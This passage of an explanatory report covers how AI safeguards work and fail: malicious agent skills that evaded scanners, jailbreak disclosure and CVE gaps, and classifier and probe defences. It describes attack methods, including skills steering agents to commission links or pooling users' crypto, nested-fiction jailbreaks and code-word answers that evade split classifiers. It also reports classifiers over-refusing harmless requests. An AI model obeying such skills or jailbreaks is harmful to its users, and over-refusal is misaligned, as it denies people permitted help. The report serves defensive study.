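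ClawHub later added a second scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026, while both scanners were in use, and found five malicious skills that neither had blocked. Two installed ordinary data-stealing programs on Macs. Another hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, more than many scanners will read, and VirusTotal passed it.

The other two skills worked without malware. One posed as a financial adviser and had the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The second had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. Opening links and making payments are normal tasks for an agent, so to detect these skills a scanner would have to determine who benefits from the instructions. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported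 them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills by documenting what each one does and running its own analysis tool on it.

Guo and colleagues measured how often such scanners work. They collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, generated another 3,214 and took 27 from the test files of existing tools. For comparison, they used 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they assumed to be harmless. These are some of the results:

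| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |

The rules in Cisco's scanner include YARA signatures and checks on the code, according to *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026). These rules caught 46.9% of skills with malicious code but only 18.7% of those with malicious instructions. When the scanner also used a language model, the rates rose to 96.5% and 83.1%, but it flagged more than a third of the harmless skills.

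Guo and colleagues ran every generated skill with a real agent in a sandbox and kept only those that did what they were meant to. Skills with malicious code typically left seven matching traces, such as a new file or a network connection. When an attack used only instructions, the researchers found no trace of it in the system calls and had to ask a language model whether it had worked.

VirusTotal did much better on the 703 skills that real attackers had published, catching 87.9%. Most of these skills were part of a few large campaigns to install ordinary malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills of that type. It caught only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords or keys in other ways. Signature scanning is therefore effective against what most attackers on ClawHub were doing, but it would be much less effective if they switched to plain instructions.

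VirusTotal's very low false-positive rate is less certain. The harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which probably included VirusTotal, so the test would have left out any skills that screening wrongly blocked. In March, *Context Matters* (2026) reported that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the skills on ClawHub. That figure probably includes Code Insight's warnings about suspicious skills, while Guo and colleagues describe the version of VirusTotal they tested as a scan by multiple antivirus engines.

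Scanners also disagree with one another. *Context Matters* compared five of them on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, and all five flagged only 33 of the same skills. Scanners do even worse when the instructions are not in the text. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) hid harmful instructions in the pictures that accompany a skill and tested five scanners on 36 such packages. The best scanner flagged four of the 36 (11.1%), and most of the alerts concerned material already in the clean versions.

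### What signatures can catch

Many people who try to jailbreak a model copy a prompt from the internet, and a signature can catch an exact copy with little computation. The defender can also see from the match which known prompt someone used. But this protection is easy to evade. In Shen and colleagues' tests, adding typos made a forum prompt work again after it had apparently been blocked.

Some tools adapt signatures to prompts. NOVA, a free Python package, has rules modelled on YARA's. A rule can list keywords or text patterns, set a threshold for similarity in meaning to an example, or have a language model answer a question about the prompt. ActiveFence's *SPIRE* describes a commercial system that combines exact matching for known attacks with a similarity search for reworded ones. Both tools rely on methods that compare or judge meaning to catch reworded attacks.

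Signatures are more useful when the prompt is inside malware. Some malicious programs now contact a language model while they run and have it write part of their code. This makes them harder to recognise, because that code is not in the file and may differ each time. But the program has to carry its prompts, and usually an API key, the password that gives it access to the model.

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, who work at SentinelLABS, the security company SentinelOne's research team, explain in *LABScon25 Replay* how they used this to find such malware. First, they wrote YARA rules for the distinctive formats of API keys and searched a year of files on VirusTotal. The rules matched more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, not malware, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled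 malware pioneer*.

They also searched program files for text structured like a prompt and used a small language model to judge whether it was malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this kind. It asks GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testing.

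The search worked because every copy of a program contains the same prompt until its author releases a new version, but someone typing a jailbreak into a chat window can change the wording with every message.

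## Why vulnerability assessments miss jailbreaks

A vulnerability assessment systematically checks an organisation's systems for known flaws, mostly by comparing software versions and settings with public lists of problems. A chatbot can pass all these checks and still give a forbidden answer to a reworded question.

### A chatbot that passes every step

Suppose a chain of garden centres puts a chatbot on its website. A web server sends each customer's message, along with a system prompt, to a model that an AI company hosts. The system prompt covers plants and orders, and forbids advice on poisoning people or animals. Before the launch, the chain hires a security firm to assess the system.

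The assessor first lists the assets: the web server, the customer database, the code library that connects to the model, and the staff accounts that can edit the system prompt. The assessor lists the model as an outside service. The next step is to identify the version of each program, usually with a scanner that queries the program over the network or reads the list of installed packages. For the model, the scanner finds at most a product name.

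The scanner then looks up these versions in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw in a product its own number. For example, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let attackers use prompt injection to read private material. A copy of GitLab with version number v has the flaw if

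16.0 ≤ v < 17.6.5,  17.7 ≤ v < 17.7.4  or  17.8 ≤ v < 17.8.2.

The comparison is simple once the scanner has identified the right product. But at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat explained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers often make it hard to tell which products a record covers. The garden centres' software is up to date, and the scanner finds no matches.

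The assessor also checks the settings and finds that the website encrypts its traffic, nobody has kept a default password, and the key that gives access to the model is stored safely.

Finally, the assessor ranks any flaws and recommends patches. Assessors usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on what a flaw could do in general, not its danger to a particular company. They also consider whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, because only 1% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 had confirmed attacks, according to the trade publication MSSP Alert. In this case, the assessor has no flaws to rank, and the firm issues a clean report.

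A week later, a customer asks the chatbot for a detective story in which a gardener explains a poisoning, and the reply includes usable instructions. The assessor followed the process correctly, but no step involved sending the chatbot a harmful request and reading the answer.

### Why jailbreaks don't fit the process

GitLab's engineers could correct the faulty code and release a new version. A jailbreak exploits behaviour the model learned in training, so there is no faulty line to correct, even when researchers can find the neurons involved in refusal. The system prompt and filters also affect whether a jailbreak works, so two companies can use the same model and have chatbots with different weaknesses. The garden centres would therefore learn little about their own product from a list of vulnerable models.

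Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce than many software flaws. The same prompt can fail once and work the next time, so an assessor who tries it only once can easily miss the problem.

The AI company may retrain a hosted model or adjust a filter after the assessment without changing anything the garden centres can see. Some companies sell dated versions of a model that are meant to stay the same, but the safeguards around them may still change. When forum prompts stopped working on a new version of GPT-3.5, Shen and colleagues could only guess that OpenAI had added a safeguard.

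It is also hard to confirm that a jailbreak has been fixed. Companies are slow to patch ordinary software too. In 2025, according to Verizon figures quoted by CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of actively exploited vulnerabilities, and took a median of 43 days. But a company that installs the right GitLab update can confirm the fix by checking the version number. Developers respond to a jailbreak with further training or a new filter, and retesting the reported prompt shows only whether that wording still works.

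A good fix may cover much more than one wording of a jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Testers can check this with new wordings from the same class, but they can't try them all.

CVSS would be little help even if the poisoning story had a CVE number. Its base score depends on harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data, and a flaw that affects none of these scores zero. The chatbot revealed no private data, changed no records and kept running. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* similarly criticises CVSS for not directly measuring reputational or regulatory damage, or harm from an AI system's behaviour. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*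 (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a separate scale for jailbreaks.

### How vulnerability institutions treat jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of security flaws since 1988 and coordinated fixes with the companies affected. It has published jailbreaks as vulnerabilities at least twice. One of these, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 2025), covered a jailbreak of one product.

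*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in April 2025, describes two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. One placed a fictional scenario inside another and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The other alternated between forbidden and ordinary questions and affected seven of the eight. Almost the same wording worked on all the affected services, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a systemic weakness. It considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their reach increased the risk.

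The CERT/CC note follows the format of a software advisory, but it has no affected version numbers and no patch. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors provided statements and altered their services, but its list of seven vendors contains a statement from DeepSeek and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI or X. DeepSeek said the report described a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as unaffected by the nested-fiction jailbreak, although the note's description lists DeepSeek among the affected services.

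MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, while CVE records individual flaws. *CWE-1427* covers the weakness behind prompt injection, in which an application builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. MITRE adds that if the main concern is jailbreaking, the root cause might be a different weakness, but does not name one. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerabilities that refer to CWE-1427.

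In one of MITRE's examples, an application asks a chatbot to compare two entries in the CWE list, and an attacker adds an instruction to one of the entry numbers. The developer can stop this by accepting only text of the form "CWE-" followed by digits. This is the usual repair, but the garden centres can't use it because a customer's question has no fixed form.

The CVE Program's rules can be read as either including or excluding jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and a developer's rules about dangerous requests could count as such a policy. But another rule says that bypassing an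 "inherently imperfect" detection or protection method should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Safety classifiers are certainly imperfect, and refusal training arguably belongs in the same group.

An earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) barred decisions based solely on the type of technology, so nobody could reject a flaw just because it involved AI. It also recommended separate CVE numbers for products that do not share the vulnerable code. A jailbreak that works on eight companies' services might therefore need eight CVE entries.

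The supplier usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw receives a CVE number. OpenAI can assign numbers for its own products, but the policy it published in November (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks. It also generally does not reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. Under the 2024 rules, a higher-level body in the programme must review such a refusal if the flaw is already public.

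The CVE programme has concentrated on other AI problems. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), its AI working group had drafted guidance by October 2025 on issues such as prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. The group thought most issues arose in applications, not in the models themselves. The July 2026 forum dealt mainly with the growing number of software flaws found with AI.

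### Should a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most detailed case against CVE numbers for jailbreaks. NVIDIA's security researchers argue that a jailbroken model is doing normal inference, applying its weights to an input as trained. They ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether a CVE number would help users find and fix a problem specific to that model. For nearly all attacks on models, they answer no to both. A CVE entry would then only repeat that language models can be jailbroken. Their main exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the affected weights are a specific file that people can identify and replace.

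NVIDIA has a good point about usefulness, because an entry that applies to almost every model and has no patch gives a maintenance team nothing to do. The argument about normal inference is weaker. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so refusing is part of a model's intended function. Faulty software also runs exactly as written, so normal operation doesn't rule out a flaw.

NVIDIA compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application, not the database. On this view, the application has failed to detect or limit hostile messages. But parameterised queries fix SQL injection, and the garden centres' developer has no equivalent, as David C pointed out for prompt injection. The CVE rules also advise against counting it as a vulnerability if the customer got past an imperfect filter. Applying both NVIDIA's view and the CVE rules could leave the jailbreak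 without an entry for the model or the application.

Supporters of wider tracking base their case on the needs of people who run these systems. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares jailbreaking a model to exploiting a vulnerability, and argues that security teams need a standard way to discuss severity because nobody will fully solve the problem. A shared record could also warn a company that a technique reported against another chatbot works on the company's own. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes the broader term "flaw" for harmful or unexpected model behaviour that CVE does not cover.

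The strongest candidates for CVE numbers are jailbreaks that give an attacker new access. If the garden centres' chatbot could issue refunds, a jailbreak might make it refund orders that nobody had placed. That attack would damage the integrity of the company's records, and a developer could fix it by having ordinary code check each refund. A more useful record for the poisoning story would list the products tested, the dates and the success rates.

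### Testing the deployed chatbot

To find jailbreaks, an assessor has to attack the chatbot and examine its replies. The tests should go through the same website customers use, with the real system prompt, filters and tools in place. MITRE advises running each test several times, and testing again whenever the model or its weights change. The garden centres may not know when a hosted model has changed, so they would also need to test on a regular schedule.

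Free tools can automate much of this. garak, which NVIDIA maintains, works somewhat like a conventional scanner. The tester connects it to a model or chatbot and chooses from a library of probes, which are sets of prompts for particular kinds of attack. garak sends each prompt several times and passes the replies to detectors, which may be simple text rules or other models. It logs the exchanges and reports the share of replies that passed each test.

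PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a set of components for building tests. The tester supplies a target and a list of objectives, such as getting the chatbot to give poisoning advice. Converters can translate or otherwise rewrite the prompts, and a second language model can talk to the target, changing its approach after each reply. A scorer judges the results, and PyRIT stores the conversations and scores for the tester to review. This takes more work than choosing probes from a library, but the tests can cover the garden centres' own rules, which a general library wouldn't include.

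It is easy to read too much into a clean report from either tool. Suppose garak sends 400 prompts five times each and records no successes in 2,000 attempts. The rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.15%, but only for prompts like those in the test. Attackers revise prompts for a particular model until one works, as MITRE notes, rather than choosing at random from garak's library. The 2,000 attempts also include only 400 different prompts, many of which may share a template. A detector may have missed some successes. If the tester connected the tool directly to the model, the results also do not describe the chatbot on the website.

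Larger searches can also miss jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 combinations of techniques. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A tester who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors had no channel for reporting security problems. Coverage of jailbreaking was 27%, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for problems described in traditional security terms.

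In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, reviewed the leading developers' arrangements and found concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

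| Developer | Route for a jailbreak report | Main conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CBRN bounty | Acceptance into the programme and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | CBRN bounty | Acceptance into the programme and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone without a non-disclosure agreement, but unpaid |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No way to describe the method and no promise of action |
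| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | General safety email address | Excluded from the bounty programme |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Excluded from vulnerability disclosure |

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because developers can often fix a particular jailbreak once they know about it. Even if Google is right that a full solution will take a long time, its engineers would benefit from a description of the jailbreak method, which the feedback buttons don't let users submit.

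In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. One unanswered email does not show how the company treats every report. The two researchers suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports for fear that a written record could help someone sue them later, but they have no direct evidence that this explains the silence.

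Their criticism of the bounty programmes rests on the published terms. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without its consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. It is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. The developers also grade the reports, using criteria that participants can't see. They have a reason to play down a successful attack on their own safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

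Some secrecy is reasonable, because a working jailbreak for weapons information is dangerous until the developer fixes it. In ordinary software security, researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for a few months and then publish. The current CVE rules also require organisations that assign CVE numbers to offer a way to request one without agreeing to terms that would prevent publication. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy, so this protection doesn't help people who report them.

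Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is closer to the practice in software security. Researchers may publish a jailbreak after agreeing on the timing with the company, and may report it to other developers. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government intervened over the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this outside pressure, not a greater risk, explains why cyber jailbreaks have a more open reporting channel than CBRN ones.

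They want every leading developer to accept reports year-round on a wide range of harms and to publish its grading criteria. Ideally, researchers could also appeal to an independent expert. Non-disclosure agreements could still cover full prompts and harmful replies, but researchers should be free to inform governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Developers should also regularly share jailbreak data with one another.

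For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a bounty from a developer-supported fund. It would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur in each model and how long they take to fix.

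Both researchers have a stake in the proposal, since they find and report jailbreaks. But a clearinghouse would deal directly with a jailbreak that affects several companies, which a single developer's bounty can't do. Deciding when a jailbreak counts as fixed would be harder than it is for an ordinary software bug, because a reworded version may still work when the confidentiality period ends.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released an early version of such a system, FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Its usefulness will depend on whether developers respond. CERT/CC published its note on the two jailbreaks in April 2025, seven weeks after notifying most of the listed vendors, and had a statement from only one by then.

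## Detectors that judge meaning, and their limits

A detector must be able to score text that matches no known signature if it is to catch a reworded jailbreak. Most such detectors use a language model. The simplest ones measure only how unusual the text is, while safety classifiers estimate whether a request or an answer is harmful.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model predicts badly. It usually works with the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. The filter lets the text through if the result is below a threshold T. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three harmless examples, scored with the small model GPT-2:

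| Sentence | Perplexity | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 | 4.92 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 | 5.47 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 | 6.95 |

With T = 6, the filter would pass the first two sentences, which have opposite meanings. It would block the third, which means the same as the first.

A common automated attack in 2023 searched for a string of tokens that made a model comply when attached to a harmful request. The search ignored readability, so it usually produced gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that perplexity filters caught all of these strings in tests but also flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. When the researchers made the search also favour readable text, its strings almost always passed a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only 20% passed one that scored it in short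 windows. Pushing harder for readability made the attack ineffective.

Windows help because a long prompt can hide a short odd string. Suppose a prompt has 480 ordinary tokens that each add 3 to the sum and 20 scrambled tokens that each add 10. The average over the whole prompt is (480 × 3 + 20 × 10) / 500 = 3.28, barely above normal. The average over a 20-token window that covers the string is 10.

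Role-play and override prompts contain no such string. A request to play a character without rules, or a notice that safe mode is off, is ordinary prose, and every window of it scores that way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a prompt injection attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. It also warns of false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics. According to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), the spread of these filters drew more attention to attacks that produce fluent text. A perplexity filter can still be useful because it removes one kind of attack and may require almost no extra computation.

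### Training a safety classifier

In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic trains classifiers to detect harmful meaning. The process has five steps:

1. Developers write two lists of rules in ordinary language, which together they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
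2. A language model without refusal training writes requests in all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents further attacks. The developers also add a large collection of ordinary, harmless text.
4. The developers fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers.
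5. They choose the scores at which each classifier blocks.

If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the lists and generate new examples, without waiting to collect real attacks.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token k, it estimates p_k, the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The software stops the answer as soon as p_k exceeds a threshold τ. Nobody can take back a decision to stop, so the score that counts for an answer of T tokens is

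max(p₁, p₂, …, p_T).

A longer answer gives the classifier more chances to catch harmful content but also to flag harmless content by mistake, so training has to penalise even a brief false alarm.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals in a public collection of multi-turn chats to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

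### What the 2025 tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and the best-known results come from different versions. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described a technique that got all ten answers with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

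But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make any chatbot useless. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version for chemical weapons only, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless subjects. They tested it automatically, using attack techniques they had left out of its training:

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
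|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | under 5% |
| Refusals of ordinary conversations | baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | baseline | 23.7% higher |

Refusals rose by about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and the rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The new version had far fewer false positives than the prototype, but nobody had spent thousands of hours trying to break the new version.

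The human testing also revealed that an error in the software around the classifiers let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### Judging the request and answer together

In later tests, Anthropic found attacks that worked because the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the answer. If the model answered in code words that the user had defined earlier, the answer could look harmless by itself.

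Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The new design needed about 50% more compute than the old one because a larger model had to check every answer.

To save money, the developers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It screens all traffic and passes on suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. A false alarm at this first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user, so the developers can make the smaller classifier very sensitive.

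### Detectors that use the model's activations

The protected model has already processed the conversation, so a detector can reuse its activations instead of starting again with the text. A linear probe, the simplest detector of this kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If h_k is the vector of activations at token k,

z_k = w · h_k + b,  p_k = σ(z_k),

where w and b come from training and σ turns the score into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on Google's Gemma 3 27B. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

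A single strange token can produce a high score, so in training they average the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_k = (1/16)(z_k + z_{k−1} + … + z_{k−15}).

Another problem is that each training label covers a whole exchange. Two answers might start with the same harmless paragraph before only one becomes dangerous, and ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to exp(z̄_k), which concentrates training on the positions where the probe detects harm. The shared paragraph then has little influence, while training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

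Other groups have also found probes to be efficient. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes recognised conversations with serious consequences about as well as medium-sized language models did, using a small fraction of the compute. The paper recommends using them as a first stage that sends doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also found them efficient against cyber misuse, but fragile when real inputs differ from the training data. Cybersecurity is hard for any detector because harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones.

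Probes are now also used with agents, since a probe can flag a request before the agent acts on it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites earlier evidence that probes work better on unfamiliar data if the software first adds an instruction describing what to look for.

A probe may still respond partly to a request's vocabulary instead of its meaning, as other researchers have argued about measurements of harmfulness. In Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. But its mistakes overlapped less with theirs, so averaging a probe's score with a classifier's worked better than averaging two classifiers' scores.

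### The 2026 system

In Anthropic's production system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs, with eight forbidden questions this time. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

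| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

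Over an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system that answered all eight questions in enough detail.

The saving in compute is the clearest result. The 3.5% is a share of the compute the older safeguards used, not of the compute used to run Claude. The difference in refusal rates is smaller than it may seem. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

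The evidence for better security is also thin, because it rests on a count of one high-risk jailbreak. If the production system were only as strong as the first design, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

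### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if jailbreaks are rare. Suppose a million prompts include 100 jailbreaks, and a detector catches 99% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Then

- real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are real: 99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

Catching every jailbreak would hardly change this share, because it would add only one real alarm. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise the share to about 50%.

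A second detector can also help, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose it checks only the 1,099 flagged prompts, confirming 95% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless prompts. That leaves 94 real alarms and 50 false ones, so about 65% of the remaining alarms are real. Probes and separate classifiers are a useful pair because they tend to fail on different exchanges.

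Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. It would be a poor basis for banning customers. It may be a reasonable basis for withholding one answer, if a missed jailbreak could do great harm. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

qM > (1 − q)B,  or equivalently  q > B / (B + M).

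If letting a harmful request through is 99 times as bad as blocking an innocent one, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though almost all requests near that threshold are innocent.

### The safety margin

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity but hasn't published such a formula. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explains that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin blocks more innocent users but lets fewer harmful requests through. It also means that a small jailbreak may unlock only requests within the margin, which the company would have preferred to allow anyway.

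For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model. Anthropic also published the four categories that the classifiers should distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
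| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with any blocks counting as false positives |

The margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth. The second category is the hardest to judge by meaning because, as with claimed professions, a hired tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing.

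After the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained another classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When a classifier blocks a request, the software notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so many users still get an answer, though from a less capable model.

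A wide margin can make a model less useful in subjects that the classifiers monitor closely. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Fable 5, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference suggests that the safeguards were triggered on roughly 40% of the questions.

Users also need to know when a classifier has intervened, or they can't report its mistakes. Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards on AI development work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then apologised and made them visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it adjusted its classifiers to new threats. In August, Anthropic changed its biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than at Fable 5's launch. Companies can change the margin in either direction,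 so any measurement of it soon goes out of date.

### Attackers who adapt

A detector that does well against old jailbreaks may still fail against new ones designed to evade it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. They did not test Constitutional Classifiers, but the human tests of those classifiers were also adaptive, because participants could change their approach after each failure and Anthropic described the prototype's design to them.

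Developers generally reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It relies on defence in depth, combining safety training, classifiers, access limits and later analysis of how people have used the model. This is meant to make a successful jailbreak hard to find and to limit what it can do.

Layering detectors helps less when the same prompts get past all of them. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 0.1% (0.1³) if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same attacks. For three text classifiers trained on similar examples, the combined miss rate is likely to be closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

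Later analysis is different because it can use an attacker's failed attempts as evidence. Suppose a classifier catches each attempt with 99% probability, independently of the others. After 69 attempts, an attacker has about a 50% chance of having got through at least once, but will also have set off about 68 alarms. Few innocent users would set off that many, so a company that counts alarms for each account could notice the attack long before the 69th attempt. An attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts is harder to spot.

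### Can a filter judge every output?

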